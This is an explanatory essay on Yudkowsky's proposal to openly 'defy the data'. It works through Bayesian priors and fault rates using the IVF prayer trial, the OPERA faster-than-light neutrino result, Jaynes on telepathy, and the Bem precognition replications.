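# "I defy the data!": when a strong prior justifies doubting an experimental result

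## What the 2007 post proposes

To defy the data is to openly reject a single experimental result because it contradicts a well-supported theory, while admitting the contradiction and calling for a replication, a repeat of the experiment to check the result. The American essayist and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that scientists treat this as a recognised public act in *I Defy the Data!* (2007), a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Researchers often doubt surprising results, but he complained that they do so furtively and that this does harm.

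Someone prompted the post by showing its author a new medical trial of intercessory prayer, in which strangers pray for patients who know nothing about it. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) had succeeded for 50% of the patients who were prayed for and 25% of the control group. By his own account, he cheerfully replied, "I defy the data" (his first wording was "I deny the data"), meaning that he was keeping his theory and thought the experiment was wrong.

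### The trial and its later history

The published figures are close to the ones he gave. In *Does Prayer Influence the Success of in Vitro Fertilization–Embryo Transfer?*, Cha, Wirth and Lobo (2001) reported that a statistician randomly divided 199 women at a Seoul hospital into two groups. Christian prayer groups in the United States, Canada and Australia received photographs of the women in one group. Some participants prayed for pregnancies, others prayed that those prayers would work better, and three more prayed for both sets of participants. Neither the women nor their doctors knew about the trial. Thirty women never reached embryo transfer. Of the rest, 44 of 88 in the prayer group (50%) became pregnant, compared with 21 of 81 in the control group (26%). Counting the thirty as failures changes the rates to 44% and 21%, so the dropouts do not account for the gap.

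The trial's p-value was 0.0013, which means that if prayer had no effect and the trial ran as described, a gap at least this wide would occur about 13 times in 10,000. It is not the probability that prayer works. Cha and colleagues had expected to find no benefit, and they called their data preliminary.

Yudkowsky liked that the claimed effect was so large, writing that blatant impossible effects are more pleasant to deal with than small ones that are merely "statistically significant". He did not explain why, but one reason is that a large effect is easier to test in a repeat trial. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 26% to 50% at p below 0.01, researchers need roughly 115 women in each group, but they need nearly 15,000 in each to detect a rise from 26% to 28%. A small difference can also come from a small error, such as a few misrecorded outcomes, whereas a doubling requires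 a large error or a real effect. Bruce Flamm, a Californian obstetrician who became the trial's most persistent critic, told the Center for Health Journalism, in *Q&A with Dr. Bruce Flamm* (2009), that small prayer studies had usually found improvements of 1% or 2%.

The post ends its story with the news that the study "had been retracted and was probably fraudulent". Yudkowsky seems to have been mistaken about the retraction. The journal took the paper off its website in 2004, and McCook's *IVF-prayer study raises doubts* reported this as a withdrawal from the site, which may be where the word "retracted" came from. But the journal's editor told the Los Angeles Times, in *Journal Is Silent in Study Dispute* (2004), that the paper had not been retracted, only removed because it was drawing more traffic than his small staff could handle. The journal later put the paper back and printed a defence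 by Cha, according to The Hospitalist's *Controversy Continues Over Prayer, IVF Study*. Flamm said in 2009 that the paper was still there, and WikiCU's *Miracle study* lists it as unretracted as of 2013. Stanford University's *Columbia University "Miracle" Study* describes it as retracted, but the dated accounts are more reliable, at least for 2007.

There was more evidence for the suspicion of fraud, though no inquiry confirmed it. Daniel Wirth, a lawyer with a master's degree in parapsychology, had designed the study and run the prayer groups. In 2004 he pleaded guilty to unrelated fraud charges involving a cable company, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison. Rogerio Lobo of Columbia University, whom the university had presented as senior author in 2001, took his name off the paper. Columbia said he had given only "stylistic guidance and editorial review" and dropped its investigation.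 Kwang Cha stood by the result. McCook reported in *Cha sues over IVF critique* that an editor had accused Cha of plagiarism over a different paper and later withdrew the accusation. When Flamm repeated the plagiarism charge in print, Cha sued him for defamation and lost.

The 50% figure therefore has no established explanation. Yudkowsky's confidence that it was wrong has to rest on what he knew before he saw it, so his argument starts with that prior knowledge.

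### From private doubt to a public act

Yudkowsky listed several ways an experiment can go wrong: design flaws, deliberate corruption, unconscious corruption, selective reporting and, "most of all", coincidence. At the usual threshold of p below 0.05, one in twenty tests where no real effect exists will look significant by luck. Coincidence is the weakest of these explanations for the prayer trial, which had a p-value of 0.0013. But a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the experiment worked, so even a very small one cannot rule out the other problems, such as a corrupted spreadsheet.

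The evidence for the theory weighs against these possibilities. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new result, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Someone with a very low prior for the power of distant prayer can take the Seoul trial fully into account, raise that probability, and still end with a posterior that favours an unidentified fault. Whether a particular prior is low enough for this has to be calculated.

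According to Yudkowsky, researchers believe that scientific etiquette forbids them from openly rejecting an honestly obtained result. When a result contradicts the dominant theory, they must either drop the theory at once or attack the experiment by alleging dishonesty, bad design or a conflict of interest. Hardly anyone drops a strong theory over one study, so researchers reject the result indirectly, through innuendo and hints of controversy. A result that specialists want to throw out should be among the first to be replicated, but innuendo attracts neither attention nor funding to it.

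The prayer trial's history supports him fairly well. Flamm wrote to the journal for nearly three years, but it published none of his letters. He told the Los Angeles Times that when he reached the managing editor by telephone, she said the journal did not want to "add fuel to the flames". His objections began to gain notice when the police arrested Wirth. Wirth's embezzlement from a cable company was poor evidence about the trial's results in Seoul, but it did more to discredit the study than any of the scientific criticism had.

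Yudkowsky proposed a standard procedure for openly defying a result. Everyone would understand defiance as a bold act, and someone else in the audience could ask whether this particular result was worth defying. If a major figure in the field defied a result, grant applicants could cite that as sufficient reason why it urgently needed replication. Other scientists could say they were waiting for the replication, without taking sides over anyone's character. Newspapers might report an experiment as "published but defied", so that the replication would be news whatever its outcome. The replicators would see their names in print, and a major journal could publish a negative result. He acknowledged that this last part was about incentives, since replication is dull work and people need a reason to do it.

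He also required the researchers to declare a minimum effect size before the replication, so that they couldn't count a trivial difference as a success, and to reach p below 0.01. For claims that had been made and refuted before, he suggested 0.001. The Seoul trial would have met the 0.01 threshold and narrowly missed 0.001. The stricter thresholds therefore offer only modest protection by themselves; more comes from collecting new data after committing to what would count as a success.

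An addendum to the post allows a scientist to defy one experiment but not several. Once the result has been repeated, the scientist must either abandon the theory or give an actual reason for rejecting the data.

### Defying, dismissing and explaining away

Yudkowsky described giving a reason to reject a result as dismissing the data. His examples of such reasons were a design flaw, a deliberate hoax, and a larger body of experiments that failed to replicate the result. He was proud that he had not done this with the prayer trial. He did not allege fraud or speculate about what had produced the numbers.

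Flamm dismissed the study, and his reasons vary in strength. He objected that the tiers of prayer made the design needlessly confusing and that the women had not consented. Both complaints are fair, and the second is serious, but neither explains why twice as many of the prayed-for women became pregnant. Other critics doubted that the prayer groups had ever existed. If they had not, the result becomes harder to explain, because the trial would have compared two groups of women who received identical treatment. The difference would then have to come from a fault in the allocation or the data, or from a very unlikely chance outcome.

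Later trials give better grounds for doubting the Seoul result. *Prayer and healing* (Andrade and Radhakrishnan, 2009) describes a trial of 1,802 heart-surgery patients. Among patients who did not know whether anyone was praying for them, 52% of those who were prayed for had complications, compared with 51% of those who were not. This is strong evidence against distant prayer working in general, but the trial did not replicate the Seoul study because it measured recovery from surgery rather than pregnancy.

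Yudkowsky ruled out ever explaining a result away, that is, claiming after the fact that the theory was compatible with it all along. A doctor would be doing this with the prayer trial if she said that ordinary biology had always allowed for such a gap, through some unmeasured factor. Columbia University's announcement, *Prayer May Influence In Vitro Fertilization Success* (2001), came close when it reported that the researchers thought "unknown biological factors" might be playing a role, though it also asked other scientists to check whether the findings were reproducible. Random assignment, however, spreads unknown factors across both groups, and the p-value already accounts for the chance of a lopsided split. Unless someone names the factor and tests it, the suggestion protects the theory without any risk of being proved wrong. Yudkowsky asked why people who offer such explanations had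 not thought of them before they defied the data.

Defying the data requires more than rejecting a result without giving a reason. The physicist Bob Park, in a newsletter item that Preposterous Universe reprinted in *Like a prayer*, recalled that he "knew it had to be wrong" before learning anything about the trial's background, on the grounds that science assumes natural causes from the start. No replication could change a belief held on those terms, whereas Yudkowsky would have had to pay up if the pregnancies had doubled again in a sound repeat. A columnist for Time, in *More Questions on Healing Prayer*, came closer to Yudkowsky's position by proposing that Columbia and the journal sponsor a properly controlled prayer study, while professing no doubts about the outcome. But the column also called the original study apparently fraudulent, which made it partly a dismissal.

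### Objections from the comments

The first commenter, Thomas Leahey, thought that philosophers had made this point long before. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out that an experiment always tests a theory together with assumptions about the experiment. In the prayer trial, "distant prayer does nothing" predicts equal pregnancy rates only if the allocation was random, the blinding held, the records were accurate and chance did not skew the results. Unequal rates show that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Leahey added that experiments also test background assumptions, often unconscious ones. He also said that the proud rejection of data in favour of theory was well documented in the history of science and was a key part of Imre Lakatos's philosophy.

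Yudkowsky answered that he did not know this literature, and asked whether it contained the part he had thought was new. In his account, defiance is an insolent act in which the scientist draws attention to the anomaly and admits that theory and result cannot both stand. He likened it to "sticking your head way out so that someone can easily chop it off", and would not call it proud. This seems a reasonable division of credit. Duhem's thesis explains why a scientist is logically free to blame the experiment, but it would let a person do so forever, against one result after another. The post adds that the scientist must admit the conflict openly and risk being proved wrong.

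Paul Gowder complained instead that Yudkowsky had his facts wrong. He said most theories survive many anomalies before anyone abandons them, and cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose "normal science" consists largely of fitting awkward results into the reigning framework. David Brayton reported that the engineers he had worked with often set strange data aside, and argued about it openly. Readers raised the objection again four years later under MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] I Defy the Data!*, a repost for discussion. One said the proposal sounded much like how science already works. Another said physicists almost never reconsider a theory because of a single experiment, since the experimenters have quite likely missed some systematic error.

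The remark about how science already works was a reply to an imagined conversation that Tyrrell McAllister had posted in that thread to show what he thought Yudkowsky was asking for. An experimentalist announces a result at p below 0.01, and a theorist defies it. The theorist, when asked, says this is not an accusation of negligence or fraud. The result could be the one in a hundred that arises by luck, and the theorist thinks that is still more likely than the theory being false. Several independent replications would change the theorist's mind. McAllister argued that suspecting a systematic error already accuses the experimenter of an oversight, even if an excusable one, while defying the data need not. His version kept the proposal's courtesy but based it too narrowly on luck. Yudkowsky's list also included flaws and fraud, and a defier can believe that something on the list explains the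 result without saying what.

The objection that scientists already behave this way is probably right about physics or engineering, but it fits medicine less well. Eight years after the journal published the Seoul trial, Andrade and Radhakrishnan still summarised it as having shown that distant prayer "facilitates implantation and pregnancy", although they were sceptical of the whole field. Readers of that summary would not learn that specialists disbelieved the result, as they would have from a label such as "published but defied".

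A commenter supported the addendum with a story that is a counterexample to it. Murray Gell-Mann, the particle physicist, recalled that in 1957 he and a few colleagues published a theory of the weak force that disagreed with seven experiments, and that all seven were wrong. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's limit of one would have forbidden this. Physicists are more likely to retell such a story when the theory wins, so it is weak evidence of how often defying the data turns out to be right. But it shows that the rule fails to distinguish seven experiments that measure different things, which may each have a separate fault, from seven sound repeats of one measurement, which leave far less room for doubt.

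## How strong the prior must be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how low a prior must be before defiance makes sense. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claimed effect is real than if it is not. If a study has a 0.001 chance of a positive result when there is no effect and a 0.8 chance when there is one (its power), the ratio is 0.8/0.001 = 800, which would overcome most people's doubts. But both figures apply only if the study worked as intended, and the fault rate is the probability that it did not.

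### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of studies are faulty, and that a faulty study produces a positive result 30% of the time whether or not the effect is real. The total probability of a positive result is then the probability that the study is sound and gives a positive result, plus the probability that it is faulty and gives one.

| Source of the positive result | If the effect is real | If it is not |
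|---|---|---|
| Sound study | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.760 | 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.001 |
| Faulty study | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 |
| Total | 0.775 | 0.016 |

The likelihood ratio is now about 49 instead of 800. Someone who gave the effect one chance in a million before the study should now give it about one in 20,000, and can say with near certainty that the experiment is wrong. Someone who started at 1% should now be at about 33%. They still think the theory is more likely to be right, but not by enough to reject the result, so they should suspend judgement. Someone who started at 10% should now be at about 84%, and for now can't justify rejecting the result.

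Only the person who started at one in a million is entitled to defy this result. The exact cutoff is a matter of choice. Remaining 95% sure that the effect is not real requires a prior probability below about 1 in 900, and remaining 99% sure requires one below about 1 in 4,800.

The same table shows that if the theory is true, the study was probably faulty. Nearly all of the 0.016 comes from faulty studies, so there is about a 94% chance that this study was faulty and only a 6% chance that it was sound but unlucky. With a false positive rate of 0.05, luck would be the more likely explanation, at about 76%, but a person who defies a very small p-value is mostly assuming that the study was faulty.

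### Why a smaller p-value hardly helps

If a sound study could never give a false positive, the ratio in the example would rise only from 49 to about 52 (0.775 divided by 0.015). A lower p-value could not raise it further, because faulty studies would still produce the result at the same rate. Halving the fault rate would double this maximum.

The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, sent from the CERN laboratory 730 km away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported from about 16,000 events that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The gap was 6.0 sigma, or six times the estimated combined statistical and systematic error. If that estimate was right and neutrinos cannot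 travel faster than light, a gap this large had a probability of about one in a billion. Particle physicists usually call a result a discovery at five sigma, or about three in ten million, according to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013).

There were good reasons for a very low prior on faster-than-light neutrinos. Relativity had passed many tests, and neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although at much lower energies. OPERA's excess was more than ten thousand times that limit. With a prior of one in a million, a naive calculation using the one-in-a-billion figure and a power of 0.8 would still give odds of 800 to 1 in favour of faster-than-light neutrinos. With the fault figures from the worked example, the probability that neutrinos travel faster than light is only about 1 in 19,000.

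Adam and colleagues wrote that they would keep looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects" and declined to offer any theoretical interpretation. CERN called for independent measurements when it announced the result, and said that a modification of Einstein's theory of relativity was an unlikely explanation. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post later remarked that the team "did all but defy their own data". That is a fair description, because they admitted the conflict with relativity and asked others to check the result, but did not call their own measurement wrong.

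The result was wrong. The following winter, the team found that a badly connected optical cable had weakened the light signal reaching the detector's master clock. The clock's electronics responded late to the weaker signal, adding about 73 nanoseconds to a delay that the team had measured in 2006 and 2007 and assumed was unchanged. They had estimated their total systematic error at 7.4 nanoseconds. They also found a smaller fault in the clock's frequency. After they corrected for both faults, the early arrival shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, less than its margin of error.

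Several physicists have argued for stricter thresholds when a claim is improbable. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) warns, for example, against inferring from a tiny p-value that neutrinos almost certainly outran light. The paper is right about priors, but a stricter threshold does little against a hidden fault. OPERA could have passed eight sigma with the cable still loose if it had recorded enough extra neutrinos, since more data shrink only the statistical error. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) offers the better remedy, which is to include uncertainty about systematic errors in the analysis instead of raising the threshold for every experiment.

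DAMA, an experiment that looks for dark matter, shows how long such a standoff can last. Its yearly rise and fall in detections has a significance of 8.9 sigma, yet *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) reports that very few physicists think DAMA is detecting dark matter, because other searches have found nothing. The disagreement is about what causes the pattern, since both sides accept that it is not due to chance.

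### Jaynes on telepathy

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes worked out a more extreme case in *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). In the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, he examined a published report of extrasensory perception (ESP). Gloria Stewart had guessed cards in 37,100 trials, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. By chance, she should have guessed about 7,420 correctly, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly got 9,410 right, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

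If telepathy and luck were the only possible explanations, the data would favour telepathy by a factor of about 10 to the power of 136, enough to outweigh any sane prior against it. But Jaynes added other hypotheses: errors in the records, a small mirror that the experimenters failed to notice, leaving out the days when Stewart did badly, and outright fabrication. He called this group "deception", though it included honest mistakes. Any of these could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could, so the odds of telepathy relative to them stay where they were before the experiment.

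Jaynes put his own prior for ESP at one in ten billion. Suppose, for illustration, that he had put deception at one in a thousand. Deception would start out ten million times more likely than telepathy and stay that way however many cards Stewart guessed. The extra hits would rule out luck. As her score climbed, the probability of deception would rise from one in a thousand to near certainty, while the probability of telepathy would never get above about one in ten million. This is why Jaynes thought that sensational data defeat their own purpose. He admitted that his calculation was crude, because it treated every guess as independent, but he did not think a better one would change the conclusion.

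Jaynes admitted that, by this argument, a person can tell the truth and be rationally disbelieved. In the late eighteenth century, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore because what they knew of mechanics made stones falling from the sky seem absurd. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine. Jaynes had a similar experience on a smaller scale when he and a colleague found a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Other researchers did not believe the result at first, but Jaynes thought they would have accepted a claim of a 50% improvement at once.

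They won people over by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose. Once luck has been ruled out, collecting more data of the same sort is nearly useless. Both episodes suggest that the proponent of a surprising result should instead open the work to people who can rule out a fault, which lowers the fault rate and raises the ceiling on how strong the evidence can be.

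### Independent repeats and shared faults

A replication helps most when it does not share the original's possible faults. In the worked example, each independent positive result multiplies the odds by 49. Starting from a prior of one in a million, a second positive result raises the probability of the effect to about 1 in 420, a third raises it to about 10%, and a fourth brings the odds to 5.6 to 1 in its favour. Yudkowsky's limit of one defied experiment is too strict for a prior this low, which allows defying two. The limit is about right for a prior of 1 in 1,000, where the first result raises the probability to 5% and the second raises it to 70%.

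A second positive result is weaker evidence if both studies use the same equipment, so that either both are faulty or neither is. Suppose a fault still gives each run a separate 30% chance of the positive result. The second result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by only about 2.8. At that rate, it takes twelve positive results to make a one-in-a-million effect more likely than not, compared with four independent ones.

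It is worse still if a faulty setup that has given the result once will always give it again. A second positive result in the example then slightly lowers the odds on the effect, because a sound study of a real effect would miss it one time in five. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police identity parades. They assumed that a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but picks out either 90% of the time in a badly run parade. If 1% of parades are badly run, and the suspect is initially equally likely to be guilty or innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses, further agreement lowers it, because unanimity is more typical of a badly run parade than of fallible witnesses correctly identifying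 a guilty suspect.

OPERA's first repeat had this weakness. In autumn 2011 CERN sent neutrinos in pulses only three nanoseconds long, so that the team could match each detection to its pulse. Twenty neutrinos again arrived early. The short pulses ruled out an error in reconstructing departure times from longer ones, but the timing signal still passed through the loose cable. A neighbouring detector, ICARUS, recorded seven neutrinos from the same beam. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, found that they arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with errors of several nanoseconds. ICARUS relied on some of the same satellite timing equipment, so the check was not fully independent. But it had its own detector and a separately calibrated fibre link, so its seven neutrinos were better evidence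 about the cable than OPERA's sixteen thousand. By June 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso, including a repaired OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

### A defied result still counts

Three days after proposing defiance, Yudkowsky published *Update Yourself Incrementally*, which seems to conflict with it. He complained that people treat any admission of contrary evidence as a defeat, when they should lower their confidence a little and wait for more evidence. His example was a coin thought to land heads 95% of the time. Such a coin should still land tails one time in twenty, so a tail is evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. A commenter on the post calculated that if the alternative is a fair coin, a tail divides the odds on the biased coin by ten and a head multiplies them by 1.9, so four heads are enough to make up for a tail.

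The two posts are compatible because a person can defy a result and still shift their belief down a little. Which side they take is separate from how confident they are. The defier who starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the theory is false ends at one in 20,000. They keep the theory, but now think it is about 49 times likelier to be false than they did before the result.

Smaller but more likely shifts in the other direction balance that large shift towards the surprising claim. Yudkowsky's post gives the general rule that the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the prior. In the worked example, someone with a prior of 1% should expect a positive result only about 2% of the time, and that result would raise their probability to 33%. The other 98% of the time, the study finds nothing and their probability drops to about 0.23%. The weighted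 average is 1%.

Updating the probability after a defied result matters most when a second result arrives. A person who defied the first result has to judge the second from one in 20,000. If they went back to one in a million each time, they could defy every experiment forever. Yudkowsky's ban on defying result after result follows from this updating, and the number of defiances allowed depends on the prior. Updating also requires a prior above zero. Jaynes called a prior of zero for ESP too dogmatic, since no evidence could ever change it.

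### When the inputs are guesses

One could object that nobody knows the prior or the fault rate, so the calculation only expresses an opinion in numbers. The table varies both to show how far this objection holds. It gives the probability that the effect is real after one positive result, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Prior | Fault rate 1% | Fault rate 5% | Fault rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
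| 1 in a million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 67% | 33% | 10% |
| 10% | 96% | 84% | 56% |

With a prior of one in a million, guessing the fault rate does no harm, because every plausible rate supports defying the data. With a prior of 10%, every plausible rate favours the effect, though the highest does so only barely. The objection matters for priors in between. Someone with a prior of 1% could reasonably believe the result, doubt it or reject it, depending on a fault rate they can't measure well. They should not defy the result, because their confidence would depend on the number they know least about.

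The 30% is also a guess. If faulty studies produced this particular result only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be about 220, and if they produced it 90% of the time, it would be about 18. The 5% figure suits a result that few errors could imitate, such as a precise value predicted in advance. The 90% figure suits a result that the experimenters badly wanted and had many ways to reach.

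Jaynes estimated priors with a method borrowed from the statistician I. J. Good, which is to imagine how much evidence would leave you undecided. Suppose somebody claims to read minds, and you ask them to name numbers you have picked between one and ten. If cheating were impossible, each correct answer would multiply the odds that the claim is true by ten. A person who would still be doubtful after five correct answers in a row, and undecided only after ten, has a prior of about one in ten billion. The method doesn't show that the prior is justified, as the history of meteorites shows, but it stops people from claiming a prior of one in a million when three correct answers would have left them undecided.

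The fault rate is easier to argue about because people can check how the experimenters kept their records, who had access to them, and how often similar studies have failed before. It is also easier to abuse, since anyone can raise it after seeing a result they dislike. A simple safeguard is to use the same figure for welcome results. Someone who assumes a 20% fault rate for the prayer trial must also assume it for a trial of a new fertility drug run at the same hospital by the same people in the same way.

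## Setting the test and accepting its outcome

Someone who defies a result must offer the other side a test that could prove the defier wrong, and must concede if it does. For example, critics and supporters of the psychologist Daryl Bem's experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, eventually agreed on such a test.

### Bem's nine experiments

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), published in a leading journal, the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Bem took four standard psychological effects and reversed the order of events. In the first experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the correct side at random only after they had guessed. They guessed right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic, but did no better than chance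 with other pictures. In the last two experiments, participants saw 48 words, typed those they could remember, and then practised 24 that the computer picked at random. They had remembered slightly more of the words they went on to practise than of the others.

Eight of the nine results were statistically significant. The average effect was small, at 0.22 standard deviations, but the combined p-value was about 3 in 100 billion. Bem gave other researchers his software and instructions and urged them to repeat the experiments, so he had done most of what one can ask of someone with a surprising result.

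### The argument over the prior and the analysis

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) published the first critique, *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, in the same journal. They put the prior odds against precognition at 10^20 to 1. These odds are extreme, but enough evidence could still overcome them. If each independent positive result multiplied the odds in favor of precognition by 49, as in the worked example above, twelve in a row would make precognition more likely than not.

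Wagenmakers and colleagues also criticised Bem's analysis, and their objections would matter even to someone with a weaker prior against precognition. They argued that Bem had partly explored his data instead of testing a fixed prediction, and that his one-sided p-values, which count only deviations in the predicted direction, could overstate the evidence. When they reanalysed the data with a standard Bayesian test, they found the evidence for precognition "weak to nonexistent".

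To produce a likelihood ratio, that test needs an assumption about how large the effect would be if it were real. If the assumption gives more weight to large effects, a small observed effect can count as evidence for chance. On such a test, Bem's eighth experiment favours chance by about 2 to 1 despite a p-value of 0.03, while his ninth favours precognition by about 6 to 1. Bem and two statisticians replied that precognitive effects should be small. They put most of the weight on effects below half a standard deviation and found that the data supported precognition. In a reply quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers' group said that varying the assumptions had confirmed their sceptical conclusions.

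Bem had a point about effect sizes, but only new data could show whether he had made choices during his research that favoured his hypothesis, since no reanalysis could reveal them.

### The first replications

Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) were among the first to collect new data. In *Failing the Future*, they repeated Bem's ninth experiment three times, with 150 participants in total, and found no effect. They had preregistered the studies, putting their plans on record before collecting data. According to Science-Based Medicine, a website run by sceptical doctors, the journal that had published Bem rejected their paper because it did not publish replications. This is the incentive problem that Yudkowsky's post was meant to solve.

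The journal relented later that year and published *Correcting the Past*, in which Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) repeated the word-memory experiments seven times with 3,289 participants. They avoided the experiments with pictures because a believer could always blame a failure on the choice of pictures. They set minimum sample sizes in advance and did not look at any results until they had stopped collecting data. One experiment gave a significant result (p = 0.04), but the overall effect was almost exactly zero. The lead investigator of the first of the seven had expected it to succeed, but came to expect null results after it failed.

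Galak and colleagues then combined all 19 experiments of this type that they could find, including Bem's. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. They checked six features of the studies, such as whether the experimenters believed in precognition, and only whether Bem ran the experiment made a significant difference. The average effect was 0.29 in his experiments and 0.02 in everyone else's.

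### Ninety experiments

Supporters of precognition had a larger collection of experiments. Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2015), in a meta-analysis also called *Feeling the future*, combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, and the likelihood ratio in favour of precognition was over a billion. Leaving out Bem's own experiments and those not designed as replications of them reduced the ratio to 3,853. Bem and his colleagues pointed out that even a ratio of a billion would leave someone who shared Wagenmakers' prior with odds of 10¹¹ to 1 against precognition.

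By this arithmetic, such a sceptic could therefore keep refusing to accept the result. But under the addendum to Yudkowsky's post, sceptics need a reason to keep doubting a result once others have repeated it, and a low prior is not a reason to think that these particular experiments went wrong. Sceptics could offer three reasons to think that they did.

They could argue that the collection was incomplete because researchers report successes more readily than failures. Bem and his co-authors had looked for unpublished studies and applied nine statistical checks. They thought the collection passed eight of them. The ninth, which allows for small studies reporting larger effects, cut the estimate to 0.01, with a margin of error that included zero.

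Another possible reason is flexible analysis. Galak and colleagues showed that Bem's eighth experiment loses its significance if one subtracts the number of unpractised words recalled from the number of practised ones, instead of using his weighted score. Either method is defensible, so a researcher can choose the more favourable one in good faith. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, one of Galak's co-authors, and two other psychologists had shown that a handful of such choices can raise the rate of false positives from 5% to 61%. They also used such choices to "show" that listening to a Beatles song had made students nearly a year and a half younger. If studies of a nonexistent effect produce significant results 61% of the time, such a result can multiply the odds that the effect is real by at most 1.6.

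The studies could also share a fault. To count as an exact replication in the meta-analysis, an experiment had to use Bem's software, and 31 did. Bem and his co-authors acknowledged that exact replications cannot reveal a flaw in the original procedure.

A determined sceptic could raise these objections against any collection of studies. They are respectable here because they lead to the prediction that the effect should disappear if researchers run the experiment in a way that prevents all three problems.

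### A test both sides accepted

The Transparent Psi Project tested that prediction. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023, *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*) invited 29 experts to help design a replication of Bem's first experiment, the one with the curtains, which had shown the largest effect in the meta-analysis. Fifteen accepted Bem's interpretation, fourteen did not, and Bem took part. After an earlier preregistered replication failed, Bem had objected that its pictures were unsuitable. This time the panel approved the change of pictures before anyone collected data.

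The team chose five points at which to examine the results and committed to announcing a conclusion only if four statistical tests agreed. If the true success rate was either at least 51% or no higher than 50%, the design had a better than 95% chance of identifying which. The data went straight to a public repository as participants made their guesses, so nobody could drop a bad session unnoticed. Outside auditors checked the software and the conduct of the sessions. The panel had approved a written conclusion for every possible outcome, which left little room to reinterpret the results.

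Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. All four tests favoured chance at the first checkpoint, and the team stopped collecting data. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that the result was 72 times more likely if people were guessing at random than if they could do better. Someone who had given the effect a 50% chance of being real should then have lowered that to about 1.4%. One of the laboratories belonged to Patrizio Tressoldi, a co-author of Bem's meta-analysis, so not all the data came from sceptics.

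The project was more than adequate for testing the 53.1% success rate that Bem had reported. But it could easily have missed a smaller one, such as 50.2%, so it did not show that precognition is impossible.

In November 2025, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues reported the newest and largest replications in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, using the same procedures online with 26,483 participants. None of their three studies found Bem's effect, but the first had a success rate of 49.48%, slightly below chance. They predicted that this would happen again, and it did in a second study with 127,000 trials, where the rate was 49.65% (p = 0.013). In a third study with 217,800 trials, the rate was 50.07%, so the below-chance result did not recur. A single preregistered confirmation had not been enough to establish the anomaly, and its p-value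 would also have narrowly missed the 0.01 threshold in Yudkowsky's post.

Believers in precognition can still explain the failures away. Walleczek and colleagues describe a theory called "experimenter psi", in which the experimenters' own psychic powers suppress the effect. They know of no reliable evidence for it. Anyone who accepts it can reinterpret every failed replication as a sign of psychic power, so no result would count against their belief.

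### What the case taught psychology

In *Fearing the Future of Empirical Psychology* (2011), LeBel and Peters judged that Bem's precognition research generally exceeded the field's standards, and found it alarming for that reason. Psychologists had to revise their beliefs about either time and causality or their own methods. If accepted methods could produce evidence for precognition, they could also produce evidence for false claims that nobody found surprising enough to check.

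The Open Science Collaboration then tested ordinary findings by repeating 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008, and reported the results in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect in the replications was half the original size. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology.

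These figures describe papers written before preregistration became common in the field. The 36% is not the share of results that were true, because the teams planned their sample sizes around the original effects and may have missed real effects that were smaller than first reported. Even so, the 5% fault rate in the worked example looks too low for psychology in 2008. A higher rate makes it easier to doubt a surprising result, but it also weakens the published evidence for the theory the doubter is defending.

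Researchers can predict to some extent which results will fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration found that surprising results replicated less often, though the correlation was only 0.24. Kekecs and colleagues describe a project in which psychologists made predictions about 21 social science experiments, 13 of which later replicated. On average, 26% of the forecasters had given a finding that replicated a 50% chance or lower. The average across all 21 was 43%, which implies about 71% for the eight that failed. Expert suspicion is therefore a good reason to run a replication, but it is wrong too often to justify the near certainty that defiance requires.

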